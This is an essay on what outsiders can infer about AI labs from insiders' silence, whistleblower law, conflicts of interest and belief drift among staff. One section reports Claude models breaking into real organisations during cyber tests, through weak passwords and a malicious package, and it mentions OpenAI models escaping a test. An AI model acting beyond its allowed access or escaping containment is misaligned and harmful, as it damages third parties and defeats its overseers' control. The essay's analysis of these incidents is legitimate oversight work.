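Suppose someone thinks a lab is as likely to behave well as to misbehave, and that he would hear about misconduct half the time. Of 100 such labs, 50 behave well, and he hears nothing about them. The other 50 misbehave, and he hears nothing about 25 of those. So 50 of the 75 labs he hears nothing about behave well, and hearing nothing should raise his belief that a lab behaves well from 50% to 67%. If he would hear about misconduct only one time in ten, he would hear nothing about 45 of the 50 bad labs, and his belief should rise only to 53% (50 of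 95).

Secret non-disparagement agreements lead outsiders to read too much into insiders' silence. Suppose an agreement cuts the chance that an outsider would hear bad news, if there were any, from one in two to one in ten. An outsider who starts out 50% confident in the lab and hears nothing bad will rise to 53% if he knows about the agreement. If he doesn't, he will rise to 67%, so the secrecy makes him 14 points too confident.

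Silence is also stronger evidence when more people would know about the misconduct. Suppose 20 people would know, each has a 5% chance of telling him, and they decide separately. He then has a 64% chance of hearing about it, and hearing nothing raises his belief that it didn't happen from 50% to 74%. If only three executives would know, he has a 14% chance of hearing about it, and hearing nothing raises his belief only to 54%. So friends on a lab's staff are more useful for ruling out a scandal that half the office would know about than for ruling out a private decision at the top. Even for the office scandal, silence is weaker evidence if all 20 have signed the same agreement, because they no longer decide separately.

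False rumours weaken the evidence slightly. If people also spread bad stories about one well-behaved lab in five, his estimate after hearing nothing is 62% in the first example, not 67%.

For silence alone to raise someone's confidence in a lab from 50% to 90%, they would have to be confident that any bad news would reach them about eight times in nine, and few people know a lab that well.

### Claude's break-ins, April to July 2026

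On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude had broken into the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude AI hacked three companies during cyber tests* (2026) dates the earliest cases to April, so for about three months an outsider with friends at the company could have believed that its testing was going fine.

In the tests, a model hunts for hidden information on a simulated network. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, the firm that built the test environments, left the models connected. In one test, the fictional target had the same name as a real internet domain, and Claude Opus 4.7 got into the real company's systems through weak passwords and unprotected access points. It reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another test, Claude Mythos 5 published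 a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems, as Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude breached three companies during security tests* (2026) describes.

Reuters reported no earlier rumour of the break-ins, and Anthropic's account makes one unlikely. The company said that neither it nor Irregular had known about the faulty set-up until it reviewed its records in late July. The organisations hadn't noticed the intrusions either, according to NDTV's *Anthropic AI Models Hacked 3 Organisations During Cybersecurity Tests*. If nobody knew, the news had no chance of reaching an outsider informally, and three months of hearing nothing should have left a 50% belief at 50%, however candid his friends were.

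Outsiders have only Anthropic's word that nobody knew before its review began on 23 July. The claim is plausible, because the company started the review two days after OpenAI announced that its models had escaped from a test, and published an embarrassing result within a week. An engineer could still have seen something odd in May and thought no more about it. Some staff did know from 23 July, and the company told the affected organisations on 27 July, but a week is too short for the absence of leaks to show much about how freely staff talk.

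The evidence had been in Anthropic's files. Its review covered 141,006 test runs, and the company admitted that it could have done more to check network logs and transcripts. If an outsider had asked a friend at the company in May whether anything had gone wrong, the friend would have honestly said no. A better question would have been who reads the transcripts of the cybersecurity tests, and how many they read.

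Bad news reaches an outsider only if somebody notices the problem and passes it on. If staff notice one failure in five and he hears about half of those, he will hear about one failure in ten and is back at 53%. Better friends can improve only his chance of hearing about failures that staff have noticed. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 companies during tests* reports that Jeffrey Ladish, who runs Palisade Research, a group that studies AI systems' hacking abilities, suspected that several top companies had had other incidents they hadn't detected or disclosed.

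These break-ins were an accident, and informal networks should do better with deliberate misconduct, because at least one person has to know about that.

### Formal routes for what friends can't say

In June 2024, shortly after the OpenAI revelations, thirteen current and former lab employees published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024). They asked companies to stop using agreements that forbid criticism about risks, and to set up an anonymous way for staff to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert body. They also wanted staff to be able to raise concerns publicly if they protected trade secrets, and to share confidential information without retaliation once other channels had failed. They argued that ordinary whistleblower law was inadequate because it covers illegal acts, and many of the risks they feared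 weren't yet regulated.

Eleven of the thirteen signatories had worked at OpenAI, and the four who were still there signed anonymously. Nanda, by then at Google DeepMind, was the only person who signed by name while working at a lab. The letter did not legally bind the companies.

California turned some of these requests into law. SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, has applied since January 2026. Under the text reproduced by FindLaw, a developer of frontier models may not make a contract that prevents certain employees from reporting a catastrophic danger, or a breach of the law's own safety rules, to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company. It may not retaliate against them for doing so either. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains how narrow some of this is:

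- **Who it covers.** Only staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents can report a catastrophic danger that breaks no law. It is unclear how many people that includes. Any employee can report a violation, such as a materially false statement about how the company manages catastrophic risks.
- **What counts as catastrophic.** The danger must be death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion of damage, from a single incident of certain kinds.
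- **What the company risks.** The fine for retaliating is at most $10,000 per violation, which is trivial for a frontier lab. An employee can also sue for damages, and the California Legislature allowed successful plaintiffs to recover their lawyers' fees.
- **Who is left out.** Contractors have no protection, because legislators removed them from the bill, as a California State Assembly analysis records. Firms that test models for the labs have none either.

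The largest developers must also give these employees an anonymous internal channel, report on it to the board every quarter, and send monthly updates to the person who complained. In January 2026, LawAI wrote that OpenAI was the only company publicly known to be in that group. Other companies have probably joined it since by training newer models, but qualifying depends partly on how much computing power a company used for training, which companies often keep private.

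Anthropic, which supported the bill, already had an anonymous line for reporting breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy. In 2024 an employee explained that reports went first to McCandlish, who was then in charge of the policy, and that staff who didn't trust him could go to the board, where the contact was Daniela Amodei. A reader pointed out that this was awkward for anyone with a complaint about her brother, the chief executive. The employee agreed and offered to suggest another director.

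SB 53 would have been of limited use in April 2026 to an engineer who noticed that Claude was inside a real company's network, because the known damage was far below the law's $1 billion damage threshold. An older California law protects employees who report what they reasonably believe to be illegal, and breaking into a company's systems might well have qualified. Someone at Irregular who wanted to report the problem would have had no protection under SB 53.

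None of these rules lets an employee tell her old housemate what she knows. Under the law, employees report to officials, and the public learns what they reported only if the officials act. Ganz and Koch, in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI*, think the protections are inadequate as written but could become much better if the state interprets them generously.

An employee who is unsure what she may report can get independent advice before she tells anyone else. Nanda's lawyer helped him change parts of his agreement, although he didn't ask to remove the secret clause. OpenAI's seven-day deadlines made such advice hard to get when people most needed it. Advisers can explain an employee's rights and tell her whether other experts would share her concern, but they must keep what she says confidential, so outsiders learn nothing from them directly.

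Former staff can also testify in public. On 5 October 2026, New York's City Council held a hearing on AI risk with witnesses from the labs and people who had recently left them, as KSAT reported in *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026). Unlike a private conversation, a public hearing lets the company and former colleagues hear exactly what a witness said and dispute it. Witnesses who volunteer may still be bound by confidentiality agreements. California protects employees who report illegal conduct to a public body holding a hearing, but lawyers would need to determine whether that covers testimony to a council in another state.

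The newest route is to put outsiders inside the companies. In September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting independent evaluators, and Altman promised that OpenAI would match this, as ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). Both promises are voluntary. Evaluators with access to logs could make it more likely that somebody notices a failure, which informal networks failed to do in the spring. But their access may be limited, as METR's is at Anthropic.

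Outsiders will benefit only if the evaluators can publish what they find. In his reply to *Asks for Anthropic*, Hatfield-Dodds listed unsolved problems with letting auditors in, including how to decide "who gets to say what about the testing". If the company decides, outsiders can infer little more from an evaluator's silence than from an employee's.

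## Money, friendship and marriage as conflicts of interest

An employee who is free to talk about her lab may still have reasons to see it favorably, such as owning shares in it or having her closest friends work there. These interests conflict with her duty to give an honest account, and they can bias it even if she never lies, because they can change what she believes.

### Who has a stake in the labs

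Equity is the largest conflict of interest for many staff. It usually vests in stages, so anyone who leaves early loses the unvested shares. When Joe Carlsmith announced in 2025 that he was going to Anthropic, a commenter under his post put the company's offers to mid-level engineers and researchers at about $550,000. Staff who want to sell their shares may be unable to. One Anthropic employee in the same discussion said he had never had a chance to sell any of his.

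Holden Karnofsky's stake is far bigger because his wife, Daniela Amodei, co-founded Anthropic. In July 2025 Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours put the family's holding in the "tens, possibly conceivably hundreds of millions of dollars". That estimate is now out of date because investors' valuation of Anthropic, which was last set at $61.5 billion before he made it, had risen to $380 billion by February 2026. A $100 million holding would have grown to roughly $500 million, allowing for the new shares the company issued.

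Some funders of AI safety work also have money in the labs. Dustin Moskovitz, the main funder behind Open Philanthropy, invested early in Anthropic. Jaan Tallinn, who gives to safety research through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, led Anthropic's first large funding round. A sceptic who briefly looked through the field's grantmakers saw financial conflicts at Open Philanthropy, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Manifund, but none at the Long-Term Future Fund.

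Groups that own no shares in an AI lab can still come to depend on its share price. Anthropic matches its employees' gifts of equity to charity. One employee said the match is three to one for relatively early staff, on up to half of their equity, and one to one for later staff, on up to a quarter. He expected the results to start showing around the following year. If much of this money goes to AI safety, many of the people who assess Anthropic will have budgets that rise and fall with the company's value.

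Outside researchers need access to the labs' models, which gives them a reason to stay on good terms with the labs. Some also take the labs' money. OpenAI, for example, funded FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems that the research group Epoch AI built to test AI models. The sceptic also mentioned a less obvious conflict of interest. Many safety researchers trained in machine learning and enjoy it, and a long pause in AI development could end the work they like best, so they may be too quick to find reasons against one.

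### Karnofsky's answer about his own stake

Wiblin asked Karnofsky whether so much money might distort his judgement and that of everyone else at Anthropic. Karnofsky called this "a totally legitimate concern" and said that listeners shouldn't trust people who speak from inside a company, and should think about their incentives. He thought it reasonable to treat the money as an especially big problem in his own case.

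He also said that he had never cared much about money, that he had made many decisions nobody who cared about it would make, and that Anthropic's success would hardly change how he lives. He neither expected nor asked anyone to believe this. He added that an AI company can do a lot of good without being trustworthy or having pure incentives.

He also argued that money is "not in a completely different category" from ideology and personal history, because most people have some agenda.

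People without shares can also be badly biased. Someone who has spent ten years warning that AI companies are reckless would find it painful to discover that one of them isn't. But people's ideologies differ, so some of their errors will cancel out for an outsider who listens widely. Equity biases everyone at a company in the same direction, so asking more employees doesn't remove the bias.

Karnofsky and his wife could reduce his financial conflict of interest by giving away their shares, but he would still be married to Anthropic's president and related by marriage to its chief executive. If he concluded that the company was making the world more dangerous, he would be reaching that conclusion about his own family. 80,000 Hours' introduction to the interview says it was impossible for people to see him as independent wherever he worked.

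Wiblin pointed out that listeners often lack the information to tell whether a decision was reasonable, so they can't just judge the arguments themselves. They stay on guard and criticise even a company they like, which he thought might be healthy. Karnofsky wasn't sure it was, and said "it's just what we have to deal with".

### Equity against friends and status

A commenter similarly asked Carlsmith why he was willing to take equity if he was going to help shape and assess Claude's character, since he would lose a great deal of money if he found that further training was unsafe. Carlsmith replied that the conflict was real, but that he gave weight to what the money could do for charity and for his own freedom and family. He said he would accept the equity for now and might give it up later. He had already planned to live so that he would be comfortable leaving or seeing the shares lose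 their value.

He doubted that refusing equity would remove the problem, because an employee paid in cash may also not want to annoy their employer. Companies could pay all safety staff entirely in cash without reducing their total pay, which would at least stop their pay from depending on the share price. He thought that if companies paid safety staff less, strong researchers who care a little about safety and a lot about pay would work on capabilities instead.

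Another Anthropic employee went further, saying that equity barely affected his decisions and that he couldn't remember ever thinking about his shares when he argued inside the company for something commercially costly. Someone answered that people don't notice everything that influences them. The employee agreed that outsiders should find this plausible, and listed the pressures he did feel: his social environment, a secure job with high status, the fear of saying something wrong or hurting someone's feelings, and the pleasure of being in the know. He thought equity was a tiny part of the total, and said readers were entitled not to believe him.

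Outsiders tend to ask about money because it is easy to count. If this employee is right, a friend who has given away all her shares could still be nearly as biased as before. Another commenter had heard the same point used to defend taking equity, but concluded that staff should refuse it and also make an explicit plan for resisting their colleagues' influence.

### Can people set an interest aside?

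His ranking rests on introspection, which is a poor guide to one's own bias. In *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (2006), a paper on audit failures, Moore, Tetlock and colleagues argued that professionals are often unaware of how far a conflict has compromised them, a process they called "moral seduction". In *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (2010), Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman tested whether people could put a conflict aside when they had good reason to.

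Their first experiment used 139 auditors from one of the four biggest accounting firms in the United States, nine of whom later withdrew their answers. Each auditor read five cases in which the accounting rules gave no clear answer. Half read that the company had hired them as its auditor, and half that they were working for an outside investor. Those working for the company approved 29% of the accounts and those working for the investor approved 21%, although nobody paid them for either answer. The auditors had reason to guard against bias, since the consent form mentioned it and they had recently come from Arthur Andersen, the firm that collapsed after the Enron scandal.

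In the second experiment, 112 people worked in groups of four: a buyer, a seller and an agent for each. They all read the same information about a company for sale. Each agent advised their client, then wrote a valuation that only the experimenter would see. An agent earned an extra $3 if this valuation was within $3 million of $14 million, the value a panel of professors had given the company.

The sellers' agents privately valued the company at $17.6 million on average, and the buyers' agents at $9.8 million. They probably believed these figures, since they had nothing to gain from slanting them and a little to lose. Afterwards they admitted that their role had influenced them but badly underestimated how much. Buyers' agents thought it had lowered their figure by $0.13 million, but their average was $4.2 million below the experts'.

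Moore and colleagues also varied how the agents earned their money. Some received a fixed fee, some a share of the result, and some the chance of future business from the client. The type of pay made no significant difference to the private valuations. In a third experiment, they paid every agent the same and varied each agent's relationship with the client. Some agents never met their client, some sat beside the client and passed papers, and some spent a few minutes chatting with the client about hobbies and home towns. This also made no significant difference, though the agents who never met their clients seemed slightly less biased. Across all three groups, sellers' agents valued the company at about $16.5 million and buyers' agents at $11.3 million.

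Millions in equity or a long marriage could still matter. Each of the two experiments had only 56 agents, about nine in each of six conditions, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect. An agent paid a share of the result gained only $2.50 when the price moved by $5 million, and nobody has run the experiment with large sums of money or with spouses.

The finding that taking a side was enough to bias private estimates does carry over to labs. If representing a stranger can bias someone's estimate within an hour, working at a lab for three years probably can too. The experiment may still overstate or understate the effect at a lab. The experimenters assigned sides at random, whereas lab staff choose theirs, and some thought well of the company before they had any interest in it. Most participants were also playing a part, with no professional reputation at risk. But the agents knew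 that the experimenters would compare their private figures with an expert panel's, and no panel can tell a safety researcher the true risk from her employer's next model.

### Why admitting a conflict may not help

The usual remedy is for the adviser to disclose the interest so that the listener can allow for it. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) found in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* that disclosure can leave listeners worse off.

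The experiment used jars of coins and 147 students. Advisers examined each jar closely and suggested a value to an estimator, who saw the jar from about three feet away for ten seconds. Estimators always earned more for accurate guesses. In one condition, advisers also earned more when the estimator was accurate. In the other two, advisers earned more when the estimator guessed high, and a warning about this incentive appeared under the advice in only one of them.

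| Advisers' incentive | Average advice | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate guesses | $16.48 | $18.16 |
| High guesses, not disclosed | $20.16 | $18.16 |
| High guesses, disclosed | $24.16 | $18.16 |

The warning made the advice another $4 less accurate. A listener who saw the warning and subtracted $3 would have ended up $1 further from the truth than one who saw no warning and took the advice as given. According to Cain and colleagues, listeners generally didn't discount enough.

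Cain's dissertation, also called *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, gives two reasons why advisers might exaggerate more after disclosure. They may raise their advice because they expect listeners to discount it, or they may feel that a listener who has been fairly warned can look after himself. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore later studied both reasons in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011). The advisers also wrote down private estimates, which they were paid to make accurate, and those who gained from high guesses privately believed that the jars were worth more.

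Listeners have trouble correcting for bias even when they understand a warning about it. In another experiment that Cain describes, 112 students answered factual questions after seeing a suggested answer that was 50% too high or too low. Some were warned that the person behind the suggestion was trying to push them one way, but the warnings had no significant effect, and their answers still followed the suggestion. Cain also cites research in which many patients accepted that gifts from drug companies might influence doctors in general, but few could imagine it of their own doctor. People with a friend at a lab may well make the same exception for that friend.

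It is less clear that friends at labs would exaggerate after a disclosure as the students did. The students were advising strangers anonymously, whereas a friend who oversells her employer may have to answer for it for years. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, report that laboratory results are mixed, and that some suggest feedback, sanctions and social norms reduce the harm. They are sceptical of the encouraging results because disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically obvious that the adviser is lying on purpose. Those experiments may be a poor guide to friends at labs, who usually aren't lying deliberately.

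Karnofsky's warning not to trust him is a very thorough disclosure, and there is no sign that making it led him to exaggerate. But Cain notes that candour about a conflict can make an adviser seem more trustworthy, so a listener who thinks "at least he's honest about it" may discount Karnofsky's claims less than before the interview. Karnofsky asked people to examine his arguments, which they can do without judging his honesty.

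### What people have given up

Another way to judge whether people mean what they say is to look at what they gave up to say it. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after four months, two months before his first equity would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said. Axios contrasted him with researchers, particularly from Google, who resigned over safety after years of work, presumably once their shares had vested.

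His timing is good evidence that he was sincere. Someone who wanted both the money and the reputation for principle could have waited until November to write the same post. He still has a financial interest, because he owns equity in OpenAI, where he used to work. People who suspect that talk of doom is a way to advertise AI could say that his warning helps those shares as well. But if the public took the warning seriously, it would probably want tighter rules for OpenAI too, so owning the shares gives him little reason to make the warning up.

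Coxon told Axios that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He feared that it would, because he thought a company under pressure to race has to cut corners, and that excessive paranoia about OpenAI and China sometimes helped to justify pushing ahead. That fear is a forecast, and giving up shares doesn't show that it is accurate. His report of no compromise so far is decent evidence in Anthropic's favour, since a departing critic had good reason to mention one, but it covers only four months and what he was in a position to see.

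Giving up equity is stronger evidence that a critic is sincere than that he is right, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose an outsider thinks a departing critic is 70% likely to be sincere, and that sincere critics are right about their lab 60% of the time and insincere ones 40%. The outsider should then think the criticism is 54% likely to be right. If he learns that the critic gave up equity and raises his estimate of sincerity to 97%, the probability that the criticism is right rises only to about 59%.

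Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written about AI risk for many years, decided not to invest in Anthropic. The decision turned out to be expensive, but how much it shows about his sincerity depends on what he expected at the time. Declining shares is no sacrifice for someone who thinks the company will fail, but if he expected Anthropic to do well, he gave up a fortune on principle. Because he declined, he can now discuss the company without worrying about the effect on his savings. His refusal still doesn't show outsiders how Anthropic behaves, because he was an outsider himself when he made it.

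In January 2026 Dario Amodei wrote that all of Anthropic's founders had pledged to donate 80% of their wealth. Karnofsky's wife is one of the founders, so this would include most of what she owns. Employees have also made pledges. One who replied to Carlsmith had made a legally binding pledge to give half of his equity to charity, and he expected to give away most of the rest.

These pledges are good evidence that the people who made them aren't mainly after personal wealth. But a promise is weaker evidence than a completed gift, and the founders still keep a fifth, so a founder with $5 billion would have $1 billion left. People who pledge also still have a reason to care about the share price. If an early employee with $10 million of equity pledged half of it, and the company added its three-for-one match in shares, charities would expect $20 million. If the price then halved, he would lose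 $2.5 million himself, but the causes he cares about would lose $10 million. An idealist might find it harder to do something that halved the price after signing the pledge than before, because he could sincerely tell himself that the money would save lives.

An employee who keeps her shares can also send a costly signal by saying something that could lower their value. One commenter under Carlsmith's post thought this worked best inside a company, where she can tell colleagues that a delay will hurt her as much as it hurts them. Outsiders often can't tell what is good for the company, and many dismiss even a warning about extinction as sales talk.

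### What critics stand to gain

Coxon gave up money but gained public attention, which many people want. Fortune (2026) reported that his post passed 100 million views within days. Jan Leike's 2024 post on leaving OpenAI, which Fortune calls nearly identical, got 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's post on leaving Anthropic in February got about 1 million in its first 48 hours.

Given these figures, fame looks like a weaker motive than it does in hindsight. Based on earlier resignations, anyone resigning for attention would have expected perhaps a few million views, with a fair chance of far fewer. But the next critic can expect more, and will know that a vivid warning spreads further than a careful one. The larger audience also doesn't make the argument any stronger, since Leike had made much the same argument to a sixteenth as many people.

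Funding can bias critics too. A campaign group whose donors fear the labs would find it awkward to announce that a lab had become trustworthy, and so would its staff, whose friends share the donors' fears. Conversely, a group that hopes for money from Anthropic's employees has a reason to soften its criticism of Anthropic. Outsiders can usually look up a group's funders, but not an employee's friendships.

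The sceptic who counted the grantmakers' conflicts ended by warning readers about his own possible biases. He said he valued future people as much as living ones, which might make him too willing to delay AI at the expense of people alive now. He was also pessimistic about the companies' plans and weakly believed that following them would lead to catastrophe two times in three. A Google DeepMind researcher who replied also disclosed his employer, and told readers to believe him only as far as they trusted his judgement and honesty. He said he would be shocked if even half of the safety staff he had in mind, at DeepMind and elsewhere, weren't strongly motivated by reducing the risk of extinction. He thought doubts about senior leaders were more reasonable, because their incentives are messier.

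## How insiders' beliefs change after they join

People who join an AI lab often think differently about it a few years later. They have learned from experiments and meetings that outsiders don't see. They may also have undergone belief drift, a gradual change caused by their surroundings and not by better evidence. Insiders find it hard to tell the two apart, since someone whose beliefs have drifted will normally think she has learned something. An outsider should give a friend's view more weight because of what she has learned and less because of drift, but usually has to guess how much of each there has been.

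### What insiders learn before anyone else

Insiders get important news early. In mid-2023, a research project at OpenAI produced results suggesting that the company could scale up reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer. Jakub Pachocki, now the company's chief scientist, writes in his essay *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) that he and a colleague stayed at the office all night, trying to take in that they would see machines meaningfully smarter than themselves in their lifetimes.

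The public first got to use an OpenAI reasoning model in September 2024, so for more than a year Pachocki had a good reason to expect fast progress and could not share it. A friend who noticed the change in him in 2023 might have wrongly attributed it to the influence of the people around him.

Insiders can also test ideas that outsiders cannot. In an online discussion of where to do safety research, one participant said that a lab's computers let people run bigger experiments and many more small ones. But at Microsoft, where the participant had worked, some teams had about as much computing power as two graphics chips of a 2017 design, less than a student can rent.

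Accurate private information can still lead to a poor judgement. Lab staff often describe a new release as their most aligned model yet. One writer suggested that they believe this because they have seen unreleased models that behave much worse. The comparison may be fair, but the released model can still misbehave regularly, and outsiders mostly want to know about that misbehaviour.

### Gao on how labs distort safety research

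Leo Gao, a safety researcher at OpenAI, wrote on LessWrong in 2026 that the thinking of safety researchers inside labs is "extremely distorted". He wanted people to consider this before taking a lab job and to keep it in mind afterward. When readers asked how the distortion worked, he replied with a list of mechanisms.

Labs influence what people choose to work on by rewarding research that makes models more capable or can go into a product. They give people little reason to ask how a safety method that works on today's models might fail on far more powerful ones. Gao also thought it was too easy for researchers to justify their work as a tiny improvement to something big instead of attempting something ambitious.

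Staff come to think that it's good for the company to go faster and win, which he thought was especially bad at Anthropic. They trust what they can see much more than abstract arguments. He thought LessWrong's readers should do this slightly more, but that people at the labs did it too much. Staff also overrate what people inside labs know and underrate work done elsewhere.

The preference for visible evidence matters a lot for AI risk because the worst predicted failures involve systems that don't exist yet. A researcher who watches a model behave well every day has a lot of evidence about that model. The case for worrying about its successors rests mostly on argument, and it may seem weaker to her each month even though nobody has answered it.

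Gao's evidence was that typical lab staff often underpredict both progress in capabilities and scary alignment failures, which he didn't think was a coincidence. He gave no figures. Someone replied that plenty of people outside the labs had underpredicted capabilities too. This is a fair objection, because a mistake that everyone makes can't show how working at a lab affects people's predictions. But lab staff see results months early, so they ought to predict better than outsiders. If they don't, something may be cancelling out their advantage.

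A wish to feel comfortable could explain both errors, since slow progress and few alarming failures would make a lab a more comfortable place to work. Company loyalty explains them less well, because it might lead an employee to exaggerate how fast her lab's models will improve.

Gao works at a lab and has little to gain by criticising his colleagues' judgement, so one reader called him a meaningful primary source. Another reader was also right to ask for concrete examples, so that newcomers could recognise the problem in themselves. Gao's list describes pressures, which can exist without changing many people's minds.

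### Whether anyone can measure it from outside

One reader agreed with Gao but worried that LessWrong's users would applaud the claim whether or not it was true. Lab staff could say almost the same about LessWrong, and the argument would depend on whose starting assumptions one preferred. The reader guessed that the distortion was much greater inside labs, and that a capable person with no prior commitments would agree after a long investigation. But the investigation would be hard to do and its results hard to communicate.

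Gao granted that LessWrong had its own distortions, in roughly the opposite direction. He doubted that anyone could easily find a place without any, and advised people to spend time in both places and try to correct for the distortions of each.

Someone objected to this, having often seen prominent people at Anthropic make a similar appeal to balance. Anyone can look moderate if they choose the two extremes after choosing their own position. Gao answered that he wasn't recommending the middle as a rule and thought LessWrong was much closer to sane, though some of its users repeated ideas without understanding them. His advice works best for someone who can say in advance which errors each place tends to produce. Averaging the two views helps only if both are wrong by about the same amount, and nobody in the discussion had a way to measure that.

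Comparing insiders with outsiders may also understate how far insiders' beliefs have drifted. One commenter claimed that labs employ more than half of the talent in AI safety, and that the whole field's view of how hard alignment is therefore depends a good deal on the labs' incentives. If so, outsiders' beliefs have partly drifted too, and a small gap between the two groups would be weaker evidence that insiders' beliefs haven't changed.

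Another reader remarked that lab staff who don't notice the distortion are behaving as the theory predicts. That may be true, but it makes the theory very hard to disprove, because it counts both agreement and disagreement from employees as confirmation. A harsher theory, from a separate discussion, has the same weakness. Its author argued that employees change how they see themselves to justify whatever the lab does, and that those who can't adjust leave or lose their jobs. A safety researcher at a lab replied that people can disagree with their employer's actions without inventing excuses for them. The researcher thought that some people do struggle with this and shouldn't work at a lab, because the job requires firm views and resistance to social pressure.

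If that is right, drift varies from person to person, and an outsider who knew a friend well before she joined has some idea of how likely her views are to shift. Where she lives may also matter. One Anthropic employee told Carlsmith that he hardly noticed his equity. He thought that a decision such as living in Berkeley or San Francisco easily had ten times as much effect as equity on how a person approaches these questions.

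### Ellsberg's warning about secret clearances

Someone replying to Gao's comment quoted Daniel Ellsberg, the military analyst who leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of American decisions about Vietnam. Before the leak, Ellsberg had advised Henry Kissinger, who was about to enter the White House and start reading highly classified intelligence.

Daniel Ellsberg told Henry Kissinger that once he had access to secret information, he would soon forget ever having lacked it. Kissinger would be aware only that he had it and most people didn't, and those people would seem like fools to him. After two or three years, he would discover that the secret material leaves out a great deal, is often inaccurate, and can mislead him as badly as a newspaper can.

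By then, however, he would have lost the ability to learn from people without clearances. Whenever one of them gave him advice, he would wonder whether they would say the same thing if they knew what he knew. This is so exhausting that people stop listening and think only about what they want the other person to believe. Ellsberg warned that this turns them into "something like a moron", and said that he had seen it happen to superiors, to colleagues and to himself.

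In a later conversation, after the American invasion of Cambodia in 1970, Ellsberg urged Kissinger to read the Pentagon Papers. Kissinger doubted that he had much to learn from them, because his administration made policy very differently. When Ellsberg mentioned Cambodia, Kissinger said that the reasons for it were very complicated. Ellsberg replied that every rotten decision about Vietnam in twenty years had been made for very complicated reasons, and pretty much the same ones. Kissinger also dismissed some people's opinions because "they didn't have clearances".

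Gao apparently replied that the warning matched his own experience exactly, and that the vast majority of lab employees have been at a lab for less than two or three years. On Ellsberg's timetable, most of them know the secrets but haven't yet learned how few questions the secrets answer.

The warning is about how people treat other people's arguments, so it applies even when the secret information is true. An engineer may know that the next model is much better at programming, which may have no bearing on whether her company would pause. If she nevertheless stops taking outsiders' arguments about pausing seriously, knowing more has made her judgement worse. The critic who was told that Anthropic's conduct would look better from behind the scenes was an outsider being treated this way.

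Much of what a lab employee knows about a model becomes public when the company releases it, often within months, while government officials may wait decades for their secrets to come out. The employee can then look back and ask how much difference the secret would have made to an outsider's argument. An outsider can also ask a friend at a lab when someone outside it last changed her mind about something important. If she joined two years ago and can't think of a case, that fits Ellsberg's warning that people with access to secrets stop learning from people without it.

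### Carlsmith before and after joining

Before joining Anthropic, Joe Carlsmith described his beliefs about the lab at length in a post, which most people who join a lab never do. He published it on 3 November 2025 and started work in the middle of that month.

Among the arguments against joining, he listed the risk that his views would drift. He wrote that the company might be an echo chamber and that people readily absorb the views of those around them. He felt lucky to have already published many of his core views about AI, and he planned to stay in touch with people who saw things differently. But he wouldn't rule out learning things that moved him closer to his colleagues' views, because he didn't think he had strong enough reason to mistrust his future conclusions. He hoped that if he came to think the job was a mistake, he would admit it and leave.

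His refusal to promise that colleagues will never persuade him is sensible, because keeping that promise would mean ignoring anything true they told him. But outsiders then have to work out whether a later change in his views was justified, and for that they need to know what he believed at the start.

In November he believed that nobody, including Anthropic, had an adequate plan for building superintelligence. He had spent much of the year writing up the plan he considered most promising, and the work had made him more pessimistic. The plan was either to get lucky or to have AI systems solve the problem. He thought that the benefits of advanced AI didn't currently justify the danger, and that the only viable excuse for building superintelligence was that someone else might do it anyway. He could imagine a time when Anthropic should drop out of the race, and he wished he were more confident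 that it would.

Around March 2026, about four months after he started at Anthropic, Carlsmith returned to part of this in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*. The essay examines capability restraint, his term for any effort to slow or stop the development of more powerful AI. His terms with Anthropic let him write about this without the company's approval.

| Question | November 2025 | About March 2026 |
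|---|---|---|
| Would a wiser world slow down? | Yes. It wouldn't let any company build superintelligence with today's knowledge | Yes, probably by several years |
| Should safety advocates work only on slowing down? | No, they should also work out how to make AI safe | No, for much the same reason |
| What could go wrong with slowing down? | It could concentrate power | It could concentrate power, lose ground to authoritarian states, provoke a backlash and prolong exposure to other dangers |
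| When should restraint end? | When people understand far better how to build superintelligence safely | It depends on the costs, which could outweigh the benefits while significant risk remains |

The first two rows show hardly any change. The last two show Carlsmith paying more attention to the downsides of restraint, as we would expect if his views had drifted toward Anthropic's. In November he had expected to worry more about misalignment, relative to threats such as AI-powered authoritarianism, than most people at Anthropic did. In the essay he complains that people in AI safety have been too unwilling to admit that slowing down might help authoritarian countries. Dario Amodei has argued for a coalition of democracies that stays ahead of its rivals in AI, so a suspicious reader could conclude that Carlsmith had picked up the concerns of his new workplace.

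But he had mentioned the concentration of power before he joined, and the essay discusses it at much greater length than the few paragraphs he gave it in November. The essay also belongs to a series he was already finishing when he changed jobs. He may just have been setting out downsides he had always believed in.

Other parts of the essay seem unlikely to be products of drift. Labs often justify racing by saying that their competitors will race anyway. Carlsmith argues that this needn't be so, using an example of two countries. The risk of extinction is 50% if one of them builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. A country that expects its rival to rush then has a reason to rush too. If it expects its rival to hold back, rushing alone would add 40 percentage points of risk, so it may well prefer to hold back too. Carlsmith adds that a country can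 bring about the race by assuming the worst about its rival.

He also thinks that AI companies whose work could kill everyone should have to make a case for its safety at least as detailed as those for nuclear power or commercial flight. He thinks it should be illegal to go ahead until a neutral third party has certified it. As he says, this is vastly more than the companies have to do now.

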